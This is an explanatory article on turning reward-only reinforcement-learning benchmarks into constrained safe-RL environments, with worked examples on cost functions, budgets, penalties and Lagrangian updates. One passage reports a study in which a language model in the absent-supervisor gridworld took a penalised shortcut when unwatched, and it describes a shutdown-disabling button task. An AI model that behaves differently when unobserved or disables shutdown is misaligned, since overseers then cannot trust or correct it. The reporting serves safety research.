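# Turning ordinary reinforcement-learning benchmarks into safe RL environments, and what counts as a cost function

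## What a cost function is and what it adds to a benchmark

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a simulator or the real world responds, and a number called the reward scores the result. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the program so it collects more reward. Researchers compare these algorithms on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks such as video games, driving courses and walking robots.

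Most of these benchmarks score only success at the task. In many applications, the agent should also avoid certain events along the way, such as a robot striking a person. Safe reinforcement learning (RL) studies how to train for a task while keeping such events rare. Its algorithms usually need a second number at each step, the cost, and a limit on how much cost may accumulate. A reward-only environment is one whose code returns a reward but no separate safety signal. Someone has to add both a cost and a limit before a safe RL algorithm can use it.

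The cost can distinguish agents that earn almost the same reward. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, plots the paths of two agents moving between goals in an arena full of hazards. The agent trained on reward alone reached 33 goals and cut straight through the hazards. The agent trained under a cost limit reached 31 goals and went around most of them. This is a single episode, so it only illustrates the point, but a ranking by reward would put the first agent slightly ahead and record nothing about the hazards.

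### The basic vocabulary

Frozen Lake is a small teaching environment in Gymnasium, a standard open-source library of RL environments that the Farama Foundation maintains. In the version that Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* page describes, a player crosses a four-by-four grid of ice from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. Four of the sixteen squares are holes:

```
S F F F      S = start
F H F H      F = frozen
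F F F H      H = hole
H F F G      G = goal
```

The agent is the program that controls the player. The state is the situation at a given moment, which here is the player's square, numbered 0 to 15. The action is the move the agent chooses, which can be left, down, right or up. The ice is slippery, so by default the player is equally likely to go in the chosen direction or in either of the two directions at right angles to it, each with probability one third. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else.

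An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards. In Frozen Lake the return is either 1 or 0, so a policy's expected return is its probability of reaching the goal.

An episode ends by termination or truncation. Termination happens when the player reaches a state that ends the episode, which here is the goal or a hole. Truncation happens when something outside the task, typically a time limit, ends the episode. On this map, the limit is 100 steps.

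The reward is 0 both when the player falls into a hole and when it runs out of time, so a return of 0 doesn't show which happened. On slippery ice, a policy that always chooses "up" can move the player only along the top row, which has no holes. The player never falls and never reaches the goal, and the return is 0. If the ice is not slippery, a policy that steps right and then down puts the player in a hole on the second move, and the return is also 0.

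### The constrained problem

Mathematically, an environment like this is a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more cost functions and a limit for each. In the definition in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced an RL algorithm of the same name, a cost function has exactly the form of a reward. It takes a state, an action and the next state, and gives a number. With a single cost function $c$ and limit $d$, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

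$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \le d.$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes when the agent follows $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The goal is to get the highest expected return available while keeping the expected accumulated cost at or below a limit $d$, called the budget. A budget is feasible if at least one policy can meet it.

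Papers often use discounting to define the problem but report results as undiscounted sums. Tomilin and colleagues do this, averaging the final policy's total cost over 128 episodes.

Frozen Lake becomes a CMDP with a cost of 1 on the step when the player enters a hole and 0 on every other step. A cost that is 1 when a defined unsafe event occurs and 0 otherwise is called a binary cost. Because a fall ends the episode, the accumulated cost is at most 1, and its expected value is the probability of falling.

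The game is small enough to solve by hand if we drop the time limit and the discounting. The best policy for the reward reaches the goal with probability 14/17, about 82%, and falls with probability 3/17, about 18%. Three budgets then have quite different effects:

- **A budget of 0.2 changes nothing.** The reward-maximizing policy already meets it.
- **A budget of 0.1 is a binding constraint**, meaning that the reward-maximizing policy violates it and the agent has to behave differently. The best achievable probability of reaching the goal drops to about 47%.
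- **A budget of 0 rules out the goal altogether.** Every route across carries some chance of a fall, so the agent has to stay in the top row and collect nothing.

An agent can achieve the 47% by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode, attempting the crossing 57% of the time and otherwise staying in the top row. It meets the budget by crossing less often, even though it crosses no more carefully than before. This is legitimate because the constraint applies to an average over episodes. Some applications instead need a constraint on every step or on the probability of a bad episode.

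### The event, the cost and the budget

To set the constraint $J_c(\pi) \le d$, the designer has to decide what counts as unsafe, how to turn that event into a number at each step, and how much of it to tolerate.

Safety Gym shows how much freedom designers have in choosing which events incur a cost. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced this suite of environments, in which simulated robots navigate a cluttered space. Its five kinds of unsafe element are hazard zones on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. In the first constrained level of the Goal task, the arena contains a vase, but the designers assigned no cost to hitting it. In the next level, hitting a vase does incur a cost.

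Designers can also assign different costs to the same event. Safety Gym's costs are binary by default. CRAX has a binary cost for exceeding a speed limit, but in its low-ceiling task the cost grows as the robot rises further above the permitted height. The *Cost Function* page in the documentation for MASA, a safe RL software library, gives an example of a graded cost, with 10 for a collision and 0.1 for being near an obstacle. A designer who picks those numbers treats one collision as being as bad as a hundred near approaches.

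Readers can judge how safe a policy is from its budget only if they know what the cost measures. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its cost per episode stays below 25. Under a binary cost, that allows an average of just under 25 unsafe steps per episode. Under the graded cost in the MASA example, a budget of 25 would cover two collisions and fifty steps near an obstacle.

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to provide the unsafe elements and a cost at every step, but deliberately left the form of the constraint to the algorithm and the threshold to the human designer of the system. A Safety Gym environment is therefore a CMDP without a budget, so two research groups can use the same environment with different budgets and get results that are not comparable.

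### Where the cost appears in the code

An RL program interacts with its environment mainly through one function, `step`, which takes an action and returns what happened. The difference between a reward-only environment and a safe RL environment can be as small as one extra value:

```python
# Gymnasium: five values
obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)

# Safety-Gymnasium: six values
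obs, reward, cost, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
```

In the standard version, documented on Farama Foundation's *Env* page, `obs` is the agent's observation of the new state, and `terminated` and `truncated` are true-or-false flags for the two kinds of ending. The last value, `info`, is a dictionary of diagnostic information. Before version 0.26 of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, `step` returned only four values, with a single `done` flag for every kind of ending, as Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* post explains.

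Safety-Gymnasium, a redesigned successor to Safety Gym, has a separate field for cost. The sample program on its *Basic Usage* page keeps separate running totals of reward and cost. A designer averages the total cost per episode over many episodes and compares that average with the budget.

Where an environment returns the cost is a matter of convention. The original Safety Gym kept the ordinary `step` function and put the cost in the `info` dictionary. The driving simulator MetaDrive does the same, and its *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* page lists a default cost of 1 for driving off the road or crashing into a vehicle or an object. Safety-Gymnasium includes two wrappers that convert between the five-value and six-value forms of `step`'s output. A wrapper is code placed around an environment that changes what it returns without changing its dynamics, the rules by which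 actions lead to new states.

A practical advantage of the five-value form is that an ordinary RL algorithm can run on it unmodified while the experimenter records the cost from `info`. This provides an unconstrained baseline, which is an agent whose cost is measured but which trains on the reward alone.

### How the CMDP became the standard framework

CMDPs are older than safe RL and were not originally a theory of safety. The usual reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), although *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) also credits work by Kallenberg in 1983 and Ross in 1985. Altman studied a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimizes one cost while keeping the others within limits. Routledge's contents list for the book includes a chapter on controlling a single-server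 queue.

Ray and colleagues proposed in 2019 that research on safe exploration should standardize on constrained RL, mainly because they thought a designer should specify safety separately from task performance instead of combining both in one reward. They wrote that CMDPs were already the "de-facto standard" for describing which policies satisfy the constraints.

The constrained MDP (CMDP) framework is still widely used. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call it the prevalent formalism of recent years. Tomilin and colleagues describe a bound on expected cumulative cost as the most widely adopted approach. *SGPC* (November 2026), which presents a new training algorithm, uses the same elements: states, actions, transitions, a reward, a cost, a discount factor and a cost limit.

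### Any bounded function can serve as a cost

The definition places few restrictions on a cost function. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines return for an arbitrary function of state and action, then uses that definition for both the expected reward return and the expected cost return. The paper also assumes that the cost lies between 0 and some maximum $C_{\max}$, so the total is at most $T \cdot C_{\max}$ over an episode of $T$ steps, or $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ over an endless one with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. A binary cost meets this assumption with $C_{\max} = 1$.

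Any bounded function of state and action, together with a budget, turns any MDP into a CMDP. The definition of a CMDP does not refer to harm, so the converted environment may not test safety.

Suppose the cost in Frozen Lake is 1 whenever the player stands on an even-numbered square, and the budget is 10. This is a valid CMDP, and a safe RL algorithm could train on it. The results would show how well the algorithm handles a constraint, but they would have nothing to do with safety. Or suppose the cost is 1 for reaching the goal. The constraint then penalizes success at the task, and an agent that always falls into a hole incurs no cost. A designer can also set a budget that no policy can meet. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that this has not happened.

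MASA's developers write that the meaning of a cost is "entirely user-defined" and ask only that it stay consistent across episodes and evaluation. Ray and colleagues consider this flexibility a strength because well-designed cost functions can express a vast range of constraints on behavior. They also address the objection that if the designer gets the cost function wrong, the agent may satisfy every constraint and still be unsafe, so using constraints only moves the original problem of specifying the right behavior. Part of their reply is that an algorithm can learn a cost function from human data, just as it can learn a reward.

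That reply is reasonable for constrained RL in general, but it helps little when someone has added a cost to a benchmark by hand. The evidence that such a cost measures safety has to come from the task and from how agents behave when trained on the reward alone.

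## What standard benchmarks contain in place of a cost function

To convert a reward-only environment, a designer first checks what it already records about unsafe events. Popular benchmarks contain several things that resemble a cost, such as large penalties for crashing and reward terms with "cost" in their names. None of these is a separate signal for unsafe events, but the designer can often build one from them.

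### Why the benchmarks have no cost function

Tomilin and colleagues compare 21 RL benchmarks and mark 13 as having no safety component. The 13 include OpenAI Gym, the Atari games and the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) mention in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that Gym did have a few early safety tasks, about interrupting and supervising an agent, but all of them used the same problem, balancing a pole on a cart.

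Standard benchmarks lack cost functions mainly because designers built them to compare learning algorithms by their returns. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron et al., 2018) presents its tasks as "performance benchmarks". With one exception, every task gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step. Evaluation episodes last 1,000 steps, so every learning curve runs from 0 to 1,000 and researchers can average scores across the suite. A cost with its own limit would have to be measured separately.

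Tassa and colleagues also tested their tasks by running learning algorithms on them, because it is "surprisingly easy" to write a task that agents solve in an unintended way. They revised each design until the physics was stable and the agents could not exploit it, and the benchmarking set contains only tasks that at least one agent solved. These checks covered the reward, so anyone who adds a cost later has to do equivalent checks on it. *dm_control* (2020), a later paper on the same software, advises against modifying the suite's domains because that would make benchmarking harder. A wrapper is consistent with this advice because it doesn't change the dynamics or the reward.

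Designers working in simulation also had little reason to count accidents, because a simulated robot that falls wastes some computing time but damages nothing. Safety-Gymnasium notes that researchers train agents mostly in simulation, "where safety concerns are minimal", and predicts that these concerns will grow as more training moves to the real world.

A designer cannot derive a cost function from the dynamics. In Frozen Lake, for example, the transition probabilities do not distinguish holes from the goal, because entering either one ends the episode. The reward marks the goal as good, but nothing in the MDP marks a hole as dangerous rather than merely unsuccessful. People know that holes are dangerous because they know that falling through ice can kill someone.

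Two sets of researchers have scored the same event differently. In the whisky and gold environment of Leike and colleagues, an agent on its way to a gold coin can drink a flask of whisky. Drinking earns it 5 points, and from then on about 90% of its moves are random. Their safety score includes the 5 points, so drinking lowers the score only by delaying the agent. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a version with the same bonus and the same randomness, but its safety score subtracts the 5 points. The dynamics are essentially the same, and the safety scores differ because the researchers chose to count different things.

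*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats how to design a cost function for each benchmark as an open problem and notes that few studies had worked on it.

### Reward terms named "cost"

Gymnasium's walking and running robots use MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Their rewards contain terms that look like costs. Farama Foundation's *Ant* page, on a four-legged robot, gives this formula:

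```
reward = healthy_reward + forward_reward - ctrl_cost - contact_cost
```

The healthy reward is 1 for each step on which the robot is upright enough to continue, and the forward reward is its forward speed. The control cost is a weight multiplied by the sum of the squared joint torques, each of which lies between −1 and 1. The contact cost is a weight multiplied by the sum of the squared external forces on the robot's body. Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, on a one-legged robot, and Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, on a two-legged runner, list a control cost but no contact cost. The default weights are very different, and together with the number of joints they fix the most that each term can subtract:

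| Environment | Term | Weight | Largest value per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-v5 | `ctrl_cost` | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| HalfCheetah-v5 | `ctrl_cost` | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Ant-v5 | `ctrl_cost` | 0.5 | 4 |
| Ant-v5 | `contact_cost` | 0.0005 | 0.039 |

The term "cost" comes from control theory, where it means whatever the controller minimizes. Tassa and colleagues call the design of their rewards "cost design".

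The control cost measures effort. A hopper that goes limp and falls has a control cost of zero on the way down, while one that uses full torque to avoid falling has the highest control cost possible. The term is also small in Hopper, where it can subtract at most 3 points over a full episode of 1,000 steps, compared with a reward threshold of 3,800.

The contact cost is a weak measure of safety because the environment clips every force component to between −1 and 1 before squaring it, which caps the large forces that a violent collision produces. The robot weighs about 911 grams, so if the forces are in newtons, each foot carries about 2.2 newtons when the robot is standing still. That already exceeds the limit, so the term can barely distinguish standing from a hard landing.

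The contact cost also differs between versions of Ant. In Ant-v4 it was off by default. In Ant-v3 and earlier, users reported that the contact forces were always 0 with some versions of the software connecting Python to MuJoCo. Two papers that report results on "Ant" may therefore have used different rewards.

Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* post recommends setting the control weight to 0 for prototyping and raising it as needed. Tuning the weight this way is sensible for a term that shapes how a robot moves, but it would be an odd way to handle a safety requirement.

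Taking the control cost out of the reward is easy but doesn't help much. Farama Foundation's *MO-Hopper* page describes a version of Hopper in MO-Gymnasium, a library of multi-objective environments, that returns the control cost as a separate number. That number still measures effort, and the environment sets no limit on it.

### Large negative rewards

Some environments do penalize an event most people would call an accident. In CliffWalking, a player crosses a 4-by-12 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking* page, each step has a reward of −1, but stepping into the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the player back to the start. The episode continues after a fall.

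The return doesn't show whether the player fell. The shortest safe route takes 13 steps, for a return of −13. A player who falls on the first move and then takes that route has a return of −113, and so does one who wanders for 113 steps without falling.

Only a fall gives a reward of −100, so a wrapper can count falls exactly by checking each reward for that value.

Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land on a pad, needs more care. Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page describes a reward that depends on position, speed and tilt, and that loses 0.3 points for each frame the main engine fires and 0.03 for each frame a side engine fires. When the episode terminates, the last step's reward is −100 if the craft crashed or flew out of view, and +100 if it came to rest. A wrapper that checks for −100 would therefore count drifting off the side of the screen as a crash. The horizontal coordinate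 usually distinguishes the two, because the craft is out of view once that coordinate reaches 1 in either direction.

The craft gets the +100 reward for coming to rest anywhere, on or off the pad, so a designer who considers an off-pad landing unsafe has to check the craft's position.

The stable version of Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page calls the 100 points an "additional" reward, but in the newer wording they replace the last step's reward. If the points were additional, the last reward in a crash would be −100 plus some other amount, and a check for exactly −100 would miss crashes. Such a check is therefore worth testing on the installed version.

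Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander-Continuous* page describes a version of Lunar Lander that splits the reward into four parts: the +100 for landing or −100 for crashing, the shaping terms, and the fuel use of each of the two engines. The first part is nearly a crash signal, but it also includes the landing bonus, so it still mixes safety with task success.

### Episodes that end

Many environments end the episode when something goes wrong, but the `terminated` flag alone is not a reliable cost because it also marks success. Farama Foundation states that the terminal state "can be positive or negative", and gives reaching the goal and moving into lava as examples. The `truncated` flag is also ambiguous, since an environment may set it when an agent physically goes out of bounds as well as when time runs out.

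In Frozen Lake, the termination flag and the reward are enough to identify a fall, because termination with a reward of 0 always means the agent fell. Farama Foundation also documents a `reward_schedule` argument that changes the reward for each kind of square. Setting a negative reward for holes creates a penalty for falling, but it would also break a wrapper that identifies falls by a reward of 0.

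MiniGrid is a collection of small grid tasks, and its maintainers present some of the ones with lava as safety tasks. In Lava Gap, the agent has to pass through a gap in a strip of lava, and in Crossing, it has to cross rivers of lava. Farama Foundation's *Lava Gap* and *Crossing* pages both contain the sentence "This environment is useful for studying safety and safe exploration." In both tasks, the observation comes with an instruction to avoid the lava and get to the green goal square.

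Neither page lists a cost or a limit, though. The reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps), and the reward for failure is 0. Lava and a timeout both count as failure, so, as in Frozen Lake, a return of 0 doesn't show which one ended the episode. If a timeout sets `truncated` and not `terminated`, a wrapper can identify lava the same way it identifies holes in Frozen Lake.

A third MiniGrid task, *Dist Shift*, also has lava but serves a different purpose. According to the Farama Foundation's page, it is adapted from one of the AI Safety Gridworlds and is meant to test an agent's ability to generalize from one layout to another. Its only instruction is to get to the green goal square.

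For the robots, termination depends on a definition of "healthy". A Hopper episode ends when the torso drops to a height of 0.7 or below, tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) or more, or when any other state variable leaves the range from −100 to 100. Reaching the height limit usually indicates a fall, but the range limit is a general check on the state. An Ant episode ends if the torso goes below 0.2 or above 1.0, so jumping too high also ends the episode.

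These limits describe a particular robot's normal posture. The maintainers advise setting the height range to suit the robot's height, and the Farama Foundation's example uses 0.48 to 0.68 for a simulated ANYmal, a commercial four-legged robot. A designer can still use the limits to define a fall. With `terminate_when_unhealthy` set to false, the episode continues after the robot falls, and in version 5 `info["reward_survive"]` is 0 on every unhealthy step. In earlier versions, a bug gave the healthy reward even on unhealthy steps, so a wrapper that uses this value to detect falls would never record one.

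Other tasks do not end when the robot falls. Half Cheetah never terminates, even if the robot lands on its back. Control Suite tasks have no terminal states, apart from one task outside the benchmarking set, so a walker that falls collects less reward until the 1,000 steps are up. The suite's `tolerance` function is convenient for defining a fall. It returns 1 when a quantity is within given bounds and, by default, 0 otherwise. One minus that value is a binary cost, once someone has chosen the quantity and the bounds.

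Using termination as a cost has a further complication, which is that the episode's end also limits how much cost the agent can accumulate.

### Lives in Atari games

In many Atari games, the player has several lives, and losing one is the nearest thing to an accident. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the software RL programs use to play these games, reports how many lives remain in `info["lives"]`, as the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page explains. A wrapper can return a cost of 1 whenever that number drops.

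That cost measures different things in different games. In Breakout, the player loses a life by missing a ball, which is just failure at the task. The collection also includes chess and tic-tac-toe, where nobody can be hurt. Losing a life also usually brings the end of the game closer, so an agent trained to maximize its score already has an incentive to avoid it.

In Breakout, an agent can also keep such a cost at zero by never serving the ball. The game doesn't start until the player presses the fire button. Until then, the screen is frozen, there is no reward, and the episode doesn't terminate, so the agent loses no lives and meets any budget.

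In the Farama Foundation's *FAQ*, the ALE maintainers "strongly encourage" researchers not to end episodes when the player loses a life, and to report it clearly if they do. This advice does not treat life loss as a cost, but a wrapper that records the loss and lets the game continue is consistent with it.

A cost for anything else, such as touching an enemy, requires more work because ALE doesn't report the positions of objects on the screen. It does offer the console's full 128 bytes of memory as an observation, and the maintainers point to a separate project, AtariARI, that extracts positions.

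### Unused numbers in `info`

The `info` dictionary often contains the most useful data for writing a cost function. According to the Farama Foundation, it can include variables that the agent doesn't observe and the individual terms of the reward.

For the MuJoCo robots, `info` contains the position and each reward term. With the default weight of 1, Half Cheetah's `reward_forward` is its forward speed. One popular family of safe RL tasks, in which a robot runs under a speed limit, began with values like these. According to Safety-Gymnasium's package page, the tasks were widely used but had "no official library", and researchers had "constructed" the costs from `info`. Safety-Gymnasium's developers then packaged the tasks. Until then, nothing ensured that two research groups using a speed cost had written the same one.

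Even when `info` includes the right quantity, it doesn't include a threshold. Half Cheetah's `info` includes the robot's speed, but the reward increases with speed indefinitely, and the documentation doesn't specify a speed limit.

The `info` entries can also change between versions. In version 5, the maintainers renamed Half Cheetah's `reward_run` to `reward_forward`. They also fixed two errors in Ant, where the control cost entry sometimes held the contact cost and the reported position lagged slightly behind the simulation. A cost computed from `info` is therefore reproducible only if the paper gives the environment's version.

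In Frozen Lake and CliffWalking, `info` contains only a transition probability. The Control Suite has no `info`. Its `step` function returns the type of step, the reward, a discount and the observation, so a designer has to get other quantities from the simulator's physics object.

### The hidden score in AI Safety Gridworlds

AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 suite of small grid environments from DeepMind, was designed to measure safety. Leike and colleagues gave every environment an ordinary reward function $R$ and a performance function $R^*$, which the agent never sees and which represents what the designers want. In some environments the two functions are identical, and the difficulty is earning the reward under awkward conditions, such as a layout that changes after training. In the others, the agent can earn reward by doing something its designers don't want, because the functions differ.

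In the absent supervisor environment, for example, the shortcut to the goal crosses a yellow tile, and a supervisor is present in half of the episodes. $R$ subtracts 30 points for stepping on the tile only when the supervisor is present, while $R^*$ subtracts them whether or not the supervisor is there. An agent trained on $R$ should learn to take the long way round only when the supervisor is present, and its lower score on $R^*$ reveals this.

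$R^*$ is still not a cost function, because it measures task success as well as safety. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing, which is safe in their environments, can have a lower $R^*$ than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

Subtracting $R^*$ from $R$ recovers some unsafe events but not all. In the side-effects environment, where pushing a box into a corner is irreversible, $R - R^*$ is the penalty for the box's position: 10 for a corner and 5 for along a wall. In the absent supervisor environment, the difference is 30 when the agent steps on the tile unsupervised and 0 when it does so under supervision, although the step is the same. In the lava environment, $R$ and $R^*$ are identical, so the difference is 0 even when the agent walks into lava.

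In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text and had several language models play them without any description of the goal or the rewards. In the absent supervisor environment, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. The gap of 14.7 is close to the 15 expected from an agent that steps on the tile once in every episode, since its two scores would differ by 30 points in half of the episodes.

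The hidden score can also be high for the wrong reason. In another environment, the agent passes a tile that may shut it down, and it can press a button to disable the shutdown. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden score of 41.27, about the maximum. Çağatan and Zhao read its episodes and found that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an item to collect and walked straight into it. A low cost can also result from this kind of mistake, so it is worth checking what the agent did as well as the total.

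The larger difference from safe RL is that the agent doesn't receive the signal. A safe RL algorithm receives the cost during training and has to keep it within a limit, whereas an agent in the gridworlds where $R$ and $R^*$ differ has to behave well without being told what counts as bad. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this can seem unfair to the agent, but argue that such situations are likely in practice and that algorithms can be designed to handle them. They trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, which learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score. This was expected, since neither had any mechanism for doing otherwise. Giving an agent $R^*$ as a training signal would remove the difficulty the environment was built to test.

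One of the gridworlds, island navigation, comes much closer to a constrained problem. A robot that isn't waterproof has to reach a goal without touching the water. The agent observes a safety signal $c(s)$, its distance in squares from the nearest water, and has to keep it above 0 at all times, including during training. Although it is written as $c$, this signal is not a cost, because higher values are safer and the requirement applies at every step instead of to a total. A function that returns 1 when the distance is 0, and 0 otherwise, converts it to a binary cost.

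*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists AI Safety Gridworlds and Safety Gym as benchmarks with cost and reward functions suited to their tasks. For AI Safety Gridworlds this is only loosely true, since MASA's developers had to add the costs themselves. MASA's *Safety Gridworlds* page describes three environments in the same style, including island navigation, each with a default cost function so that constrained algorithms can use it.

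### Results of the audit

The last column lists events that a wrapper could detect. Whether they are worth constraining is a separate matter.

| Environment | What it offers | What is missing | What a designer could extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | −100 for a fall; the episode continues | A signal separate from the reward | Falls, from a reward of exactly −100 |
| Lunar Lander | −100 for a crash or for leaving the view | A signal for crashes alone | Crashes, from the last reward and the horizontal position |
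| Frozen Lake | Termination in a hole, with reward 0 | Any difference in return between a fall and a timeout | Falls, from termination with reward 0 |
| MiniGrid lava tasks | Termination in lava, with reward 0; a stated safety purpose in two tasks | A cost and a budget | Lava contact, from termination with reward 0 |
| Hopper | Termination when "unhealthy"; a control cost in the reward | A signal for falls alone | Falls, from torso height and angle |
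| Ant | Termination when "unhealthy"; control and contact costs in the reward | A contact measure that registers hard impacts | Abnormal torso height; contact forces, if read before clipping |
| Half Cheetah | Speed and control cost in `info`; no termination | A speed limit and a definition of a fall | Speeding, once someone sets a limit |
| Atari | Number of lives in `info`, for games that have them | A link between losing a life and harm | Lost lives; other events from the console's memory |
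| DeepMind Control Suite | Reward from 0 to 1; access to the physics | Termination, `info` and any unsafe event | Any event definable from the physics state, using `tolerance` |
| AI Safety Gridworlds | A hidden score for task and safety combined | A separate cost that the agent can train on | Some events from $R - R^*$; water contact from the distance signal |

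## Why a penalty in the reward does not replace a constraint

The simplest way to use a wrapper that detects an unsafe event is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the event happens. This needs no second signal, budget or safe RL algorithm, so a designer should check whether a penalty would be enough before adding a cost function. If the event must never happen, a large enough penalty is sufficient. If the event is acceptable up to some limit, a fixed penalty often can't keep the agent within that limit.

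### A one-step example

Suppose an episode consists of one choice. "Fast" gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, "slow" gives a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0, and the cost budget is 0.3. If the agent picks fast with probability $p$, its expected reward is $0.4 + 0.6p$ and its expected cost is $p$. Expected reward rises with $p$, so the best policy within the budget picks fast 30% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.58.

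Now drop the cost and subtract a penalty $w$ for picking fast. The expected reward becomes $0.4 + (0.6 - w)p$. This is a straight line in $p$, so unless it is flat, its maximum is at one end:

| Rule | Best policy | Task reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below 0.6 | Always fast | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty of exactly 0.6 | Any mixture | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Penalty above 0.6 | Always slow | 0.4 | 0 |
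| Budget of 0.3 | Fast 30% of the time | 0.58 | 0.3 |

No penalty makes the 30% mixture the only best policy. With a penalty of 0.6, the mixture ties for best with other policies, including always picking fast, which has more than three times the permitted cost.

The same happens in Frozen Lake. The best crossing succeeds with probability 14/17 and fails with probability 3/17, so the best policy changes at a penalty of 14/3, or about 4.7, per fall. With a smaller penalty, it always attempts the crossing and falls 18% of the time. With a larger one, it never attempts the crossing. Under a budget of 0.1, the best policy is between these two, and no penalty makes it the only optimal policy.

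Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why a penalty does not replace a constraint in general. Subtracting a penalty still leaves an MDP with a single reward, which always has an optimal policy that never randomizes, whereas in a CMDP every optimal policy may have to randomize. With $n$ constraints, some optimal policy randomizes in at most $n$ states, so a CMDP with one cost function needs randomization in at most one state.

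Szepesvári also points out that randomization is hard to justify in many applications because it makes decisions difficult to explain or reproduce. But a penalty can still fail when randomization is ruled out. If we add a third action, "medium", with a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3, it becomes the best single action within the budget. A penalty makes medium better than slow only if $w$ is below 0.33, and better than fast only if $w$ is above 0.71, so no value of $w$ makes medium the best choice.

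If medium earned 0.7 instead, any penalty between 0.43 and 1 would make it optimal. A fixed penalty can therefore work when the environment has good intermediate behaviors and the designer can find the right value.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method keeps the penalty but adjusts its size during training. In the example with two actions, it works with the expression

$$L(p, \lambda) = 0.4 + 0.6p - \lambda\,(p - 0.3).$$

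The multiplier $\lambda$ is the current penalty per unit of cost. An ordinary RL algorithm changes the policy to increase $L$, and a separate rule updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

where $J_c$ is the measured cost, $d$ is the budget and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty grows while the cost is over budget and shrinks while it is under. It can't go below zero, so the agent never earns a bonus for unsafe events.

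Suppose $\eta$ is 0.2, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and the agent finds the best policy after every update. At first it always picks fast, so the cost is 0.7 over budget and $\lambda$ rises by 0.14 per update, reaching 0.70 after five updates. Slow is then better, so the cost drops to 0, which is 0.3 under budget, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.06 per update, to 0.64 and then 0.58. At 0.58 fast is better again, and the cycle continues.

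To stay near 0.6, $\lambda$ has to rise in about 30% of updates and fall in the other 70%. Over a long run, the agent therefore picks fast about 30% of the time, as the budget requires. But at any moment its policy either always picks fast or always picks slow, so an experimenter who stops training and keeps the last policy gets one of those two.

Szepesvári simulated a similar problem with one state and two actions. When the multiplier changed more slowly than the policy, the policy kept swinging between extremes. When the policy changed more slowly than the multiplier, it settled on the right mixture of actions, but only after many oscillations. Szepesvári found it surprising that nearly all papers on learning in CMDPs with two update speeds make the multiplier the slower one.

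In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) also describe a slowly changing multiplier as the usual arrangement. They explain that the basic update tends to oscillate because it responds to the accumulated excess cost. PID control, a variant from 2020, steadies the multiplier by adding a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is rising.

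Spoor and colleagues write that training with the optimal fixed multiplier is equivalent to solving the constrained problem. Szepesvári calls this line of argument "seriously flawed". In the one-step example, both are partly right. At $\lambda = 0.6$, $L$ equals 0.58 for every $p$, which is the best reward available within the budget. So the optimal multiplier gives the right value but doesn't identify the policy that achieves it.

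### When a fixed penalty is enough

With a budget of 0 in the one-step example, the agent must always pick slow. Any penalty above 0.6 achieves that, so the designer doesn't need to find an exact value.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large the penalty must be for a broad class of problems. The designer lists the unsafe states. A state is irrecoverable if it isn't yet unsafe but leads to an unsafe state whatever the agent does. Their example is a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic and that an agent reaches an unsafe state within $H^*$ steps of entering an irrecoverable one. They then change the environment so that an agent entering an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of $-C$ on every step.

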